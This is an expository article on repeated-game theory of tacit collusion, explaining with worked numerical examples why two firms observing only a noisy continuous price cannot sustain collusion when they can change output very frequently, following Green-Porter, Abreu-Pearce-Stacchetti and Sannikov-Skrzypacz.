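# Why collusion fails when firms can change output often and information arrives continuously

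## What must firms see and do to hold output down together?

Firms in the same market collude when they jointly hold output below the level each would choose for itself, which raises the price and earns them all more. Whether they do this tacitly or through a secret cartel agreement, they usually cannot go to court when a partner sells more than its share. Each firm must therefore find it in its own interest to keep output low, given how the others will respond if it does not. Economists study this problem with the theory of repeated games, in which players face the same choice again and again and can base today's decision on what they saw before. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved that two firms selling the same good cannot collude at all if they see only a noisy, continuously moving price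 and can change output very often.

### A market with two firms

Suppose two firms sell an identical good, production costs nothing, and the price equals 1 minus total output. A firm that produces q while its rival produces q′ earns q(1 − q − q′). A monopolist would maximize profit by producing 1/2, which gives a price of 1/2 and a profit of 1/4. Two firms that split this output equally produce 1/4 each and earn 1/8 each.

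A firm that cared only about today's profit would not choose 1/4. The most profitable reply to a rival's output q′ is (1 − q′)/2, so the best reply to 1/4 is 3/8. A firm that cheats this way lowers the price to 3/8 and earns 9/64, while its rival, still producing 1/4, earns 3/32. The only outputs that neither firm would want to change are 1/3 each. This is the static, or Cournot, equilibrium, in which each firm maximizes its current profit given the other's output. Each firm then earns 1/9, which is the benchmark for "no collusion".

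| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly split | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 and 1/8 |
| One firm cheats | 3/8 and 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/64 and 3/32 |
| Static equilibrium | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 and 1/9 |

Collusion therefore raises profit 12.5 percent above the static level, and cheating raises it a further 12.5 percent until the rival responds.

### When each firm can see the other's output

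If the firms met only once, each would produce 1/3. Repetition changes this because a firm that cheats now can lose profit later. The weight of that loss depends on the discount rate r, which measures how much less firms value later profit, and the period length Δ, during which a firm cannot change its output. Profit one period ahead is worth δ = e^(−rΔ) times the same profit today. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year and yearly decisions, the discount factor δ is about 0.90.

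In the simplest scheme both firms produce 1/4 until somebody deviates, and 1/3 for ever after. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels*, a lecture chapter on repeated markets of this kind, tests such a scheme by comparing average discounted profits. A loyal firm earns 1/8 in every period. A cheat earns 9/64 once and 1/9 from then on. Loyalty pays if

1/8 ≥ (1 − δ) · 9/64 + δ · 1/9,

which holds whenever δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. This is not a demanding condition. At 10 percent a year, the firms satisfy it as long as they can answer a cheat within about six years. More firms make it harder, because each one's share of the monopoly profit shrinks while its one-period gain from cheating grows, from 1/64 with two firms to about 1/20 with ten. With ten firms the threshold is 0.75, and it approaches 1 as the number rises further. Bizzotto and Hinnosaar (2026) describe the usual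 view that follows from such calculations, which links collusion to repeated dealings among patient firms.

Firms below the threshold can each settle for an output between 1/4 and 1/3, or they can threaten a punishment worse than the static equilibrium. Suppose that after any deviation both firms produce 1 for a single period, which drives the price to zero, and then return to 1/4. If either firm fails to take part in the punishment, they repeat it. A firm loses nothing by taking part, since it cannot earn anything while its rival produces 1, and taking part gets both firms back to 1/4 sooner. Cheating now gains a firm 1/64 but loses it the next period's profit of 1/8, so the threshold drops from 9/17 to 1/8.

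These punishments never happen, because each firm knows that the other would see a deviation and respond. Neither firm deviates, so an observer of the market would see only the monopoly price.

### When firms see only a noisy price

Real firms often cannot see how much their rivals sell. A firm can give one client a secret discount, or ship a little more than its quota, without leaving a direct trace. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that this makes policing a collusive agreement "a problem in the theory of information". A firm with poor sales has to decide whether a rival cheated or demand was weak.

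*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the firm to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. With a fair die, the gambler should lose about 15 rounds in 50. Losing 20 proves little, since the excess is only one and a half standard deviations. Losing 400 in 1,000 is the same rate of loss, but over the longer record the excess is about seven standard deviations, and hardly anyone would go on playing.

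Let the price be 1 minus total output plus a random shock that neither firm observes. This is imperfect monitoring, because each firm sees only a noisy signal of the other's output. Suppose the market quotes a price every second, each with an independent shock of variance σ², and firms can change output every Δ seconds. The shocks over one period sum to a total with variance Δσ². Averaging divides that total by Δ and its variance by Δ², so the average price has variance σ²/Δ. Halving the period therefore doubles the variance of the average price that firms observe.

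Sannikov and Skrzypacz work through a numerical example in this very market, with time measured in years and σ = 0.03. The average price over a year then has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the average over a day one of 0.57, which is larger than the monopoly price itself. A firm that cheats by producing 3/8 lowers the expected price by 1/8. In a yearly average that is a drop of four standard deviations. In a daily average it is about a fifth of one. (The model also allows prices below zero on bad days. Sannikov and Skrzypacz call this unattractive and accept it for the sake of a clean argument; their result survives in a version with bounded prices.)

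Noise of this sort is Brownian information, which arrives continuously in small noisy movements that each reveal little. It is named after Brownian motion, a random path without jumps whose changes over separate periods are independent and normally distributed. Poisson information arrives as separate sudden events, each of which can reveal a lot by itself. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, give examples of both. Colluding chemical firms can follow the futures price of their product almost continuously, and they occasionally learn which seller a large client has bought from. Members of a team see their project progress gradually, and occasionally something breaks. The two types cover many cases because, by a theorem of probability theory, any stream of news can be split into a Brownian part and a Poisson part if its increments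 are independent and identically distributed while actions stay fixed.

### Price wars that nobody deserves

When the price is noisy, firms cannot carry out a threat to punish any deviation forever, because they do not see deviations. They can only punish low prices. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, proposed a scheme in which firms agree on a trigger price and hold output down as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below the trigger, all of them produce the static equilibrium output for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to prices in that time, and then resume collusion. This is a public strategy, meaning that it depends only on what every firm has seen (here, past prices) and not on a firm's private record of its own output. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, points out that a firm whose rivals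 all follow public strategies gains nothing by using its private record, because that record does not help it predict what they will do.

Write α for the probability that the price falls below the trigger although everyone has complied, π_C for a firm's profit in a collusive period and π_N for its static profit, and let T − 1 be the number of periods a price war lasts. Green and Porter's formula for the total discounted profit of a firm that complies is then

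V = π_N/(1 − δ) + (π_C − π_N)/(1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)α).

The first term is what the firm would earn without collusion. The second is the gain from colluding, which shrinks as α rises or wars grow longer. Neither α nor the length of wars can be zero, because only the risk of a war keeps firms from producing more than the collusive output. At that output, the profit from selling slightly more must equal the loss from making a war slightly more likely.

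In the example market, suppose the firms set output once a year, r is 10 percent, σ is 0.03, and a price below the trigger ends collusion for good. To hold output at 1/4 each, the firms need a trigger of about 0.445. A firm that then raises its output by a small amount ε gains ε/4 this year and raises the probability of a war by 2.5ε. A war would cost it about 0.10 in discounted profit, or four fifths of a year's collusive earnings, so the expected loss equals the gain. A firm that raised its output to 3/8 would set off the war with 99 percent probability. Even if both firms comply, there is a 3.4 percent chance each year that weak demand pushes the price below 0.445, which happens on average after about thirty years. This risk reduces the gain from collusion over the static profit by roughly a quarter.

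Such a punishment, triggered although nobody cheated, is a false alarm, or in statistical terms a type I error. In Green and Porter's equilibrium every price war is a false alarm. Each firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to cheat, so it learns only about demand from a low price. The firms still go to war because none can do better than its static output while the others produce theirs, and because complying in the good periods would stop being worthwhile if firms were known to forgive low prices. In earlier models, such as James Friedman's of 1971, firms could infer a deviation with certainty and never had to carry out the punishment. Green and Porter concluded that repeated collapses in price, which observers had often read as failed attempts to form a cartel, may be part of a cartel that works. In their illustration, an industry with weekly prices, a 2.5 percent chance of a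 false alarm in each collusive week and price wars that last ten weeks would have about one price war a year. Those figures are close to the ones Porter estimated for American rail freight in the 1880s.

### The best symmetric scheme

Green and Porter's firms can adjust the trigger price and the length of the price war. A lower trigger means fewer wars but more temptation to cheat, as Levin notes, and a longer war deters cheating better but loses more profit. Robert Porter found that the best scheme of this type is often one in which firms never resume collusion, according to *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), which reproduces part of a 1992 survey by David Pearce.

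Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti dropped the restriction to such schemes in 1986. They considered every plan in which the firms all produce the same amount after any history of prices, and asked what the firms could achieve. The best plan, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz summarise it, has two regimes. In the collusive regime the firms produce less than the static output, and they switch to a price war if the last price fell below a critical level. In the price war they produce far more than the static output. They are willing to do so because a low price in this regime makes a return to collusion more likely, so a firm that produced less would prolong the price war. The decision to stay in a regime or switch depends only on the latest price, and the firms only ever produce one of two quantities.

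According to the passage from Pearce's survey, firms go to such an extreme because a milder punishment, though it would cost less each time, has to cover a wider range of prices, which separates cheating from bad luck less well. Take monthly average prices in the example market, again with σ at 0.03. A price of 0.4 is only about one and a half times as likely when one firm produces 3/8 as when both produce 1/4, while a price of 0.2 is about sixteen times as likely. Firms that punish very low prices severely and overlook the rest get the same deterrence with fewer false alarms. The harsh threat deters cheating, as flooding the market did when output was visible, but the firms must now expect to carry it out.

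Both schemes give incentives through value burning, a punishment that lowers the firms' total payoff, so every false alarm hurts the firms as a group. Transfers would avoid this loss because they move present or future payoff from one firm to another and leave the total unchanged. For example, a suspected firm might pay its rival a fine or give up some market share for a while. But the firms would have to know which of them to penalize, and in a market for identical goods the price falls by the same amount whichever firm overproduces.

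## Does the ability to react quickly help or hurt cooperation?

When firms can see each other's output, reacting quickly helps them collude. A firm that cheats keeps its extra profit only until the others respond, so a faster response reduces its gain and brings the punishment sooner. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), lists frequent interaction among the conditions that favor collusion. In its example, two firms compete on price, and a firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole market until both set prices again. Firms that set prices every month can collude if they value profit a month ahead at half of today's profit or more. Firms that set prices once a year would have to value profit a month ahead at about 94 percent of today's. Customers can therefore make collusion harder by buying larger amounts less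 often. The US government bought vaccines in bulk, which made each auction more tempting to win and delayed the next one, where rivals could have retaliated.

Robert Axelrod similarly recommended more frequent interaction in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), as one way to give the next move more weight in today's decision. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, point out that this reasoning is recommended in the main textbooks on industrial organization and antitrust regardless of what firms can observe. In theory, the reasoning is robust only if players see one another's actions perfectly.

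### Three ways to be faster

The first economists to show that frequent action can damage cooperation were Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. They separated three changes that the usual argument runs together:

1. The players' discount rate falls, so they care more about later payoffs.
2. The period length Δ falls, so players can change their actions more often.
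3. The reporting lag falls, so players learn sooner what has happened since the last report.

Under perfect monitoring, lowering the discount rate, shortening the time between decisions and shortening the reporting lag all help collusion in the same way. The firms in the example market could collude if the discount factor e^(−rΔ) was at least 9/17, and the discount factor depends only on the product of the discount rate r and the time between decisions Δ. Firms with a discount rate of 10 percent and yearly decisions are therefore in the same position as firms with a rate of 5 percent and decisions every two years. The reporting lag works in the same way. If firms could change output every day but saw each other's figures only every two years, a firm that cheated could overproduce for two years before anyone responded, as if it had fixed its output for that time.

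Under imperfect monitoring, lowering the discount rate and shortening the period are no longer equivalent. With a lower discount rate, firms that observe a yearly average price still observe the same average, but they care more about its future consequences. A shorter period also makes the next period's profit count for more, but it gives firms less information when they decide whether to punish. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024), describe this trade-off. Pearce and colleagues proved that a lower discount rate always widens the possibilities for cooperation, while a shorter period and a shorter reporting lag both narrow them when the discount rate is small.

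According to the folk theorem, a family of results, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. The theorem concerns discount factors close to 1, and e^(−rΔ) approaches 1 when either r or Δ approaches zero. But the proofs hold the quality of the signal in each period constant while the discount factor rises, so they do not show that players who interact very often can cooperate as well as very patient ones. In the usual version of the model, players receive a report at the end of each period, so shortening the period also shortens the reporting lag. An earlier version of the work, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1988), states that shortening the period can then "destroy all incentives for cooperation".

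### When the event is bad news

In the model behind these results, two partners choose each period whether to cooperate or cheat. For colluding firms, cooperating means keeping output low. Neither partner sees the other's choice, but both see the sudden events of Poisson information, and their actions affect how often these events occur. An event can be good news, such as a breakthrough in a joint project, or bad news, such as a breakdown, which happens more often when someone cheats.

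Payoffs are per unit of time and measured relative to the static equilibrium, in which both players cheat and each earns 0. If both cooperate, each earns π. A player who cheats while the other cooperates earns π + g, so g is the gain from cheating. In a simple symmetric scheme, the players cooperate until a signal of some chosen kind triggers a punishment, which is to play the static equilibrium forever. As before, α is the probability of a false alarm in one period, and β is the probability that a punishment starts when one player cheats.

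If v is the average payoff from this scheme, a player who cooperates gets

v = (1 − δ)π + δ(1 − α)v.

The first term is the payoff of the current period, and the second is the value of continuing if no punishment starts. A player who cheats for one period gets (1 − δ)(π + g) + δ(1 − β)v. In the best scheme the two amounts are equal, because the players would otherwise be punishing more than deterrence requires, and they pay for every punishment themselves. Setting them equal gives δ(β − α)v = (1 − δ)g. Substituting this into the first equation gives

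v = π − g/(β/α − 1).

The players therefore lose g/(β/α − 1) to false alarms. This loss depends on β/α, which is how many times more likely a punishment is after cheating than after cooperation.

Suppose now that the event is bad news. It arrives at a rate λ when both cooperate and at a rate Lλ when one cheats, where L is greater than 1. In a very short period the probability of an event is close to λΔ in the first case and LλΔ in the second, so a player who cheats makes it L times as likely. If the players punish when an event occurs, β/α approaches L as the period shrinks, and the best symmetric payoff approaches

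v = π − g/(L − 1).

The same formula follows without algebra. Cheating adds L − 1 units of risk for every unit that players face when no one cheats. To deter cheating, the added risk must cost the cheat g, so the risk that players face when no one cheats costs them g/(L − 1).

With π = 1 and g = 1, an event that comes five times as often after cheating gives v = 0.75, so the players keep three quarters of what perfect cooperation would earn. If the event comes only twice as often, v is 0, because punishment severe enough to deter cheating also falls on players who haven't cheated, and their losses cancel the entire gain from cooperating. In general, v is positive only if L exceeds 1 + g/π. In the example market of two firms, if each could choose only between outputs of 1/4 and 3/8 while collusion lasted, g would be 1/64 and π, the gain over the static profit, would be 1/72. Collusion would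 then need an event that cheating makes more than 2.125 times as frequent.

Suppose, for example, that the event occurs once a year on average when both players cooperate and five times a year when one cheats, and that the discount rate is 10 percent. Ending cooperation for good after the first event would be far harsher than necessary. The players can instead use a public random draw that ends cooperation with a probability of one in thirty after each event, so that cooperation lasts about thirty years on average. Without the draw, they can suspend cooperation for a limited time after every event, as Wolitzky (2024) notes for a similar scheme in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*. Here about four months would be enough. The average payoff is 0.75 in both cases.

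The discount rate r does not appear in the formula for v. If it fell to 5 percent, the players could halve the probability that an event ends cooperation, but the end of cooperation would cost them twice as much, and the two effects cancel. Wolitzky makes this point about symmetric schemes in general. Patience matters only for whether the scheme works at all, because the players cannot threaten to take away more than the whole value of future cooperation. As Δ shrinks, this requires

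r < λ((L − 1)π/g − 1).

In the numerical example the right-hand side is 300 percent a year, and any plausible firm's discount rate is below that. But if the event came once in a hundred years under cooperation and once in twenty under cheating, the limit would be 3 percent. Players with a discount rate of 10 percent could not cooperate on the basis of such rare news, even though L would still be 5.

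### What a longer period adds

Reacting quickly hurts cooperation even in the bad-news case, where the players earn 0.75. Suppose the same two players each had to fix an action for a whole year and received all the news in one report at the end. They could then punish only if the report showed five or more events, which would happen with a probability of about 0.4 percent if both cooperated and 56 percent if one cheated. Innocent players would almost never be punished, and they would earn 0.99. Stricter cutoffs would bring their payoff even closer to 1.

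Players who choose a new action every hour cannot do this, because they almost never see more than one event in a period. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, consider players who punish only when two or more events fall in the same period. Such a coincidence is strong evidence of cheating, since in the example it is about 25 times as likely when one player cheats. But its probability in each period is proportional to Δ², so halving the period cuts that probability to a quarter but only doubles the number of periods. With hourly periods, a player who cheated constantly would see two events in the same hour about once in seven hundred years. That is too rare to deter anyone at ordinary discount rates, so the players have to punish single events instead, which also happen every year to players who cooperate.

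The table shows the best symmetric payoff for different period lengths, with π and g again set to 1 and a discount rate of 10 percent. In the bad-news column, the event comes once a year under cooperation and five times a year when one player cheats. In the good-news column, the two rates are reversed.

| Period length | Bad news | Good news |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Three months | 1.00 | 0.42 |
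| One month | 0.99 | 0 |
| One week | 0.96 | 0 |
| One day | 0.80 | 0 |
| One hour | 0.75 | 0 |

With these payoffs and this discount rate, cooperation would fail even under perfect monitoring if players had to fix their actions for more than about seven years, because a cheat would enjoy its gain for too long. The usual argument for quick reaction is therefore correct when periods are very long. In the bad-news column, players who act weekly still keep almost all of the gain from cooperation, so most of the damage from quick reaction occurs when periods are shorter than a week.

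Bigoni and colleagues argue that if the hourly players agreed to wait until the end of December, count the year's events, and punish if there were five or more, the delay itself would strengthen the incentive to cheat. Suppose that no event has occurred by the end of November. A player who then cheats throughout December has less than one chance in ten thousand of causing five events before the count. Nothing deters either player from cheating for the rest of the year, and each knows that the same is true of the other. Players who had to fix their actions in January could not take advantage of a quiet autumn. The longer period helps them because it gathers a lot of evidence and prevents them from responding to it halfway through. Pearce and colleagues found that delaying reports can help for a related reason, even when players can still change their actions.

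### When the event is good news

If the event is a sign of cooperation, players have to punish one another for its absence. A long absence is good evidence of cheating. In the example, the event comes on average five times a year if both players cooperate and once a year if one of them cheats, so the probability of a whole year without it is 0.7 percent under cooperation and 37 percent under cheating. Players who act once a year and punish after a year without the event earn 0.98, almost as much as in the bad-news case.

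Over a short period, an event is unlikely whether firms cooperate or cheat. The probability of a month without an event is 66 percent under cooperation and 92 percent under cheating. For a day, the figures are 98.6 and 99.7 percent. As the period shrinks, both probabilities approach 1, so β/α also approaches 1 and the loss from false alarms, g/(β/α − 1), grows without limit. Making the punishment milder or less likely does not help, because it reduces α and β in the same proportion. With monthly periods, the loss is about 2.5, while cooperation is worth 1. In this example, firms cannot sustain cooperation when the period is shorter than about nine weeks.

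In a daily version of the scheme, 98.6 percent of days are empty even when both players cooperate, and each empty day must carry some risk of punishment. Cheating raises that share by only about one percentage point, so the risk must be substantial to deter it. Players who cooperate would face that risk almost every day, and they would be better off playing the static equilibrium from the start.

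Rewarding players when good news arrives, rather than punishing them when bad news arrives, fails in a symmetric scheme because players already in the best equilibrium have nothing better to look forward to. They could make room for a reward only by starting from a lower payoff, and their average payoff over rewarded and unrewarded periods could not then exceed that starting payoff. Wolitzky explains this using continuation values, the payoffs that players can expect from the next period on. When periods are very short, a period without news is so uninformative that the continuation value has to stay the same after it. Bad news can lower the continuation value, but good news would have to raise it above a level that is by definition the highest.

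More patience cannot restore cooperation, because the condition that β/α must exceed 1 + g/π does not include the discount rate. Wolitzky shows that for short enough periods, symmetric cooperation fails at every positive r. The first two meanings of "faster" differ most clearly here. The discount factor approaches 1 whether the discount rate falls towards zero or the period shrinks, but players who act once a year can keep cooperating in the first case, while cooperation fails altogether in the second.

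Collusion does not fail for lack of information over the year as a whole. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, measure how detectable cheating is by taking the proportional change it causes in the probability of each signal, squaring it, and averaging over the signals that players see when all comply. They then divide detectability by 1 − δ, which measures how much players discount over one period. If the ratio is very small, every equilibrium stays close to static play. If it is very large, and the public signals reflect each player's action separately, players can attain any payoffs that improve on the static equilibrium for all of them. In the example with short periods, detectability is about 16Δ for bad news and 3.2Δ for good news, while 1 − δ is about 0.1Δ. The period length Δ cancels, so the ratios are about 160 and 32 however often the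 players act, and halving the discount rate doubles both.

By this measure, faster action does not change the amount of information relative to discounting. It changes how much of it players receive and use at a time. The good-news players fail to cooperate because, under a symmetric scheme, they can respond to a bad signal only by lowering both players' payoffs together. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that asymmetric equilibria, which the 1991 paper did not explore, may achieve some cooperation in its setting even where symmetric ones achieve none.

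For schemes that do rely on lowering payoffs, Fudenberg and Levine find two requirements that must hold as the period shrinks. They study one long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived opponents, a case they describe as essentially equivalent because there, too, no other player can gain what the long-lived player loses when punished. First, β/α must stay above 1 + g/π, so that false alarms do not use up the whole gain from cooperation. Second, the added risk of punishment from cheating per unit of time, (β − α)/Δ, must not fall to zero, or the threat becomes too remote to deter cheating. Punishing after a single piece of bad news can satisfy both requirements. Punishing only after two pieces in the same period satisfies the first but not the second, and punishing when good news fails to arrive does not satisfy the first. With Brownian information, where cheating shifts only the average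 of a noisy signal, no cutoff for punishment satisfies both.

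## Why does collusion vanish as firms change output more often?

If firms can change output often enough and see only a noisy price, false alarms cost them more than they could gain from collusion. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved this for markets with three features:

1. New information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
2. Firms can change output quickly in response to it.
3. The public signal depends only on the firms' total output.

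### The model and the claim

The model is the example market with a more general demand function. The firms set output at times 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on. The average price over each period is P(Q) + ε, where Q is total output, P(Q) falls as Q rises (in the example, P(Q) = 1 − Q), and ε is the normal shock with variance σ²/Δ.

The theorem holds as long as a monopolist's marginal revenue falls with output and each firm has more capacity than it would ever want to use. These assumptions ensure exactly one static equilibrium, in which both firms produce the same amount.

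Proposition 1 of the 2007 paper concerns symmetric schemes, in which both firms produce the same amount after any history of prices. It states that the highest profit a firm can earn in such a scheme approaches the static profit as Δ approaches zero. This holds for any fixed positive discount rate, however low. (The same limit applies to asymmetric schemes and to payments between the firms, though the proof then needs a further idea.)

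### Reducing the problem to one period

The proof builds on the central technique of *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986), which reduces the repeated game to a family of one-period games. Today's price affects the firms' incentives only through the profit they expect from the next period on, however complicated their plan is. If v is the highest average profit that any symmetric scheme can deliver, the firms can promise themselves at most v after a good price and threaten themselves with a lower average profit after a bad one.

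Sannikov and Skrzypacz then make collusion easier than it really is. They let the firms threaten zero profit forever, which is the worst possible punishment because a firm can always earn zero by producing nothing. They also require the scheme to deter only one form of cheating, in which a firm switches to its most profitable output for one period. If collusion fails under these assumptions, it also fails when punishments are milder and firms can cheat in other ways.

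Let D be the amount by which this switch raises the cheating firm's rate of profit. When both firms in the example market are supposed to produce q, D is (1 − 3q)²/4, or 1/64 at the monopoly split of 1/4 each. One period's profit has a weight of 1 − δ in the average. This weight is close to rΔ for short periods, so cheating for one period raises a firm's average profit by about rΔD.

Punishment costs the cheat at most v, which cannot exceed half the monopoly profit, or 1/8. To deter cheating, the firms must therefore make punishment more likely by at least rΔD divided by 1/8. With α again the probability of punishment when both firms comply and β the probability when one cheats, this means

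β − α ≥ 8rDΔ.

At a discount rate of 10 percent a year and outputs of 1/4, the right-hand side is 0.0125Δ. If the firms set output daily, cheating for a day has to raise the probability of punishment by only about 3 in 100,000. Short periods need very little deterrence, so whether collusion survives depends on how many false alarms the firms have to accept to get it.

### Why the best test is a cutoff

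Lemma 3 of the paper shows which prices should trigger punishment. Punishing after a given price deters cheating to the extent that cheating makes that price more likely, but it causes false alarms whenever the same price occurs while both firms comply. The firms therefore get the most deterrence for a given risk of false alarms by starting with the price that has the highest ratio of likelihood under cheating to likelihood under compliance, then adding others in descending order of that ratio.

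With normal noise this order is simple. If cheating lowers the expected price from μ to μ′, the probability of a price x under cheating, relative to compliance, is

exp[(μ − μ′)(μ + μ′ − 2x)Δ/(2σ²)],

which rises steadily as x falls. The best test punishes every price below some cutoff c and no price above it. It also applies the full punishment to every price below the cutoff, because a milder one would have to extend to less telling prices.

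When firms observe yearly average prices, they can come close to punishing only very low prices, which are strong evidence of cheating. A yearly average of 0.42 is ten times as likely when one firm produces 3/8 as when both produce 1/4, and the price falls to that level or below with a probability of 0.4 percent when both comply. A daily average that is equally strong evidence would have to lie almost eleven standard deviations below the expected price, which would practically never happen, whether or not anyone cheated. A threat to punish such a price would deter nobody, because the firms cannot make the punishment severe enough to compensate for its rarity.

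### How many false alarms a cutoff produces

By Lemma 2, a cutoff test just strong enough to deter cheating has a false-alarm probability of nearly order √Δ, where Δ is the length of a period. When the period becomes a hundred times shorter, the required deterrence falls to a hundredth, but the probability of a false alarm falls only to about a tenth.

To see why, measure prices in standard deviations of the average price, each of which is σ/√Δ. If cheating lowers the expected price by m, it shifts the distribution down by

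s = m√Δ/σ

standard deviations. Suppose the cutoff lies z standard deviations from the expected price under compliance, where z is negative. Then α is Φ(z), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z, and β is Φ(z + s). The difference between them is the area of a narrow strip of width s, which equals s times the height of the curve at some point z* inside the strip. Write φ for that height, and CΔ for the deterrence that the firms need. Then sφ(z*) = CΔ, and so

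φ(z*) = (Cσ/m)√Δ.

The firms need deterrence of order Δ, and the strip that provides it has a width of order √Δ, so its height must also be of order √Δ. The probability of a false alarm is the area of the whole tail to the left of the strip. Far from the centre, the area of a normal tail is roughly the curve's height at the tail's edge divided by the edge's distance from the centre. This distance grows very slowly as Δ shrinks, because a small step outward greatly reduces the curve's height. In the example, shortening the period from a day to a minute moves the cutoff only from 4.1 to 4.8 standard deviations below the expected price. The probability of a false alarm therefore shrinks almost as slowly as √Δ.

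The formal proof fits a rectangle under the tail. For any number a slightly greater than 1, the stretch between az* and z* − s lies entirely to the left of the cutoff, and the curve there is at least as high as φ(az*). Since the normal curve is proportional to e^(−z²/2), φ(az*) is proportional to φ(z*) raised to the power a², and is therefore of order Δ^(a²/2). The rectangle's width, (a − 1)|z*| − s, increases as Δ shrinks, so α exceeds a constant times Δ^(a²/2) once the period is short enough. Because a can be arbitrarily close to 1, the exponent can be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

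### Why price wars cost more than collusion earns

The equation for v from the bad-news example still holds, with π now standing for each firm's full profit while both comply, because a false alarm leaves the firms with nothing. Rearranged, it reads

(1 − δ)(π − v) = δαv.

The left-hand side is the most that collusion in the current period can add to profit, and the right-hand side is the expected cost of a false alarm at the end of that period. In the example market, π is at most 1/8. For collusion to be worthwhile, v must be at least the static profit of 1/9. The left-hand side is then at most about rΔ/72 and the right-hand side is at least about α/9, so collusion can be worthwhile only if α is at most rΔ/8. At a discount rate of 10 percent, this means at most one false alarm every eighty years on average.

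Suppose the firms try to hold output at 1/4 each and use the mildest test that could deter a switch to 3/8. If they set output daily, the test produces a false alarm about once in 120 years, which is rare enough for collusion to be worthwhile. If they set output hourly, it produces one every 18 years, and they would be better off not colluding. If they set output every minute, it produces one every two years and four months.

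Collusion still fails in the limit if the firms choose an output between 1/4 and 1/3, although this reduces the temptation to cheat. If output is below the static level by a fixed margin, however small, the gain from cheating stays above some fixed amount. The required deterrence is then still of order Δ and the probability of false alarms is still of nearly order √Δ, so collusion fails once the period is short enough. As Δ approaches zero, the firms' output and profit must therefore approach their static levels, which proves the proposition.

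A later version of the argument starts from how much profit the firms can afford to lose. *Supplement to "The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions"* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) shows that if firms give up profit of order Δ in each period, where Δ is the length of the period, they get deterrence of at most about order Δ^1.5, but they need deterrence of order Δ. Making the period a hundred times shorter cuts the deterrence they need to a hundredth and the deterrence they can get to about a thousandth. When sudden bad news reveals cheating, false alarms and deterrence shrink at the same rate, so some cooperation can survive.

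### Two months of prices in one test

Comparing periods of length Δ and 2Δ shows where the loss comes from. Suppose first that the firms in the example market set output monthly and start a price war whenever a month's average price is below 0.19. Over two months, the probability of a false alarm is 0.27 percent. If one firm produces 3/8 in both months, the probability of a war rises to about 7 percent.

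Now suppose the firms can change output only every two months. They could still look at each month separately and go to war if either price was below 0.19. This would deter cheating about as well as before, because a cheat now gains for twice as long but also faces two tests. (It deters slightly less, since punishment for a low price in the first month comes a month later.) But they can do better by using the average price over both months and going to war if it is below 0.27. Cheating still raises the probability of a war by the same amount, but the probability of a false alarm falls to 0.07 percent, about a quarter of what it was.

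The joint test is better because it uses the two prices together. A very low price followed by a high one suggests that demand was briefly weak, but firms that test each month separately start a price war anyway. Two fairly low prices in a row suggest cheating, but firms that test separately don't detect it if each price is just above the cutoff.

Longer periods also give a firm that cheats more time to profit, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that the better information outweighs this when periods are short. Collusion is therefore most profitable at some intermediate period length.

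### Why firms cannot agree to wait

Firms that can change output monthly cannot sustain collusion by acting as though they could change it only every two months. Under such a plan, they would keep output at 1/4 for two months, ignore the first month's price until the end of the second, and then apply the joint test. The delay would strengthen the incentive to cheat, as Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, point out for delayed punishment in general. Sannikov and Skrzypacz give three reasons why the plan fails.

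First, each firm will react to the first month's price. If that price is 0.5, as expected, the second month's price would have to fall below about 0.03 to bring the two-month average under the cutoff. A firm that produces 3/8 in the second month then causes a price war with a probability of only about 1 in 2,000, compared with 3.6 percent under the monthly test, so it has a strong incentive to cheat. If the first month's price is 0.2, a price war is a real danger, and a firm will want to produce less than 1/4 to prevent it.

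Second, each firm knows in the first month that it can react in the second. If it overproduces and the price stays high, it keeps the extra profit, but if the price turns out low, it can still cut output before the test. This makes overproducing in the first month less risky, so each firm produces more from the start.

Third, each firm expects its rival to react. After a first-month price of 0.2, the probability of a war is about 5 percent if both firms keep producing 1/4. If one of them cuts its output to 0.2, the probability falls to about 2 percent. That firm gives up 12 percent of its profit for the month, while its rival earns 10 percent more because the price rises. Both firms benefit from avoiding the war, so each would like the other to make the cut. Each firm therefore overproduces even more in the first month, because it keeps all of the extra profit but can expect its rival to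 bear part of the cost of preventing a war.

According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, the third effect is the one that makes collusion impossible. The first two describe only how a single decision maker would respond to new information, and being able to respond would benefit that decision maker. It harms the two firms because both respond, and each leaves part of the repair to the other.

### How fast profit falls

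Sannikov and Skrzypacz calculate how much collusion survives in the example market, with a discount rate of 10 percent a year and σ at 0.03. They put bounds on the best collusive profit, because its exact value depends on details such as the firms' capacity. They find the upper bound by letting the firms threaten zero profit forever, and the lower bound by letting them threaten only a permanent return to static output. If the firms can change output 100 times a year, the upper bound is 0.113, so collusion raises profit by at most 1.5 percent from the static level of 0.111. Full collusion would raise it by 12.5 percent, to 0.125.

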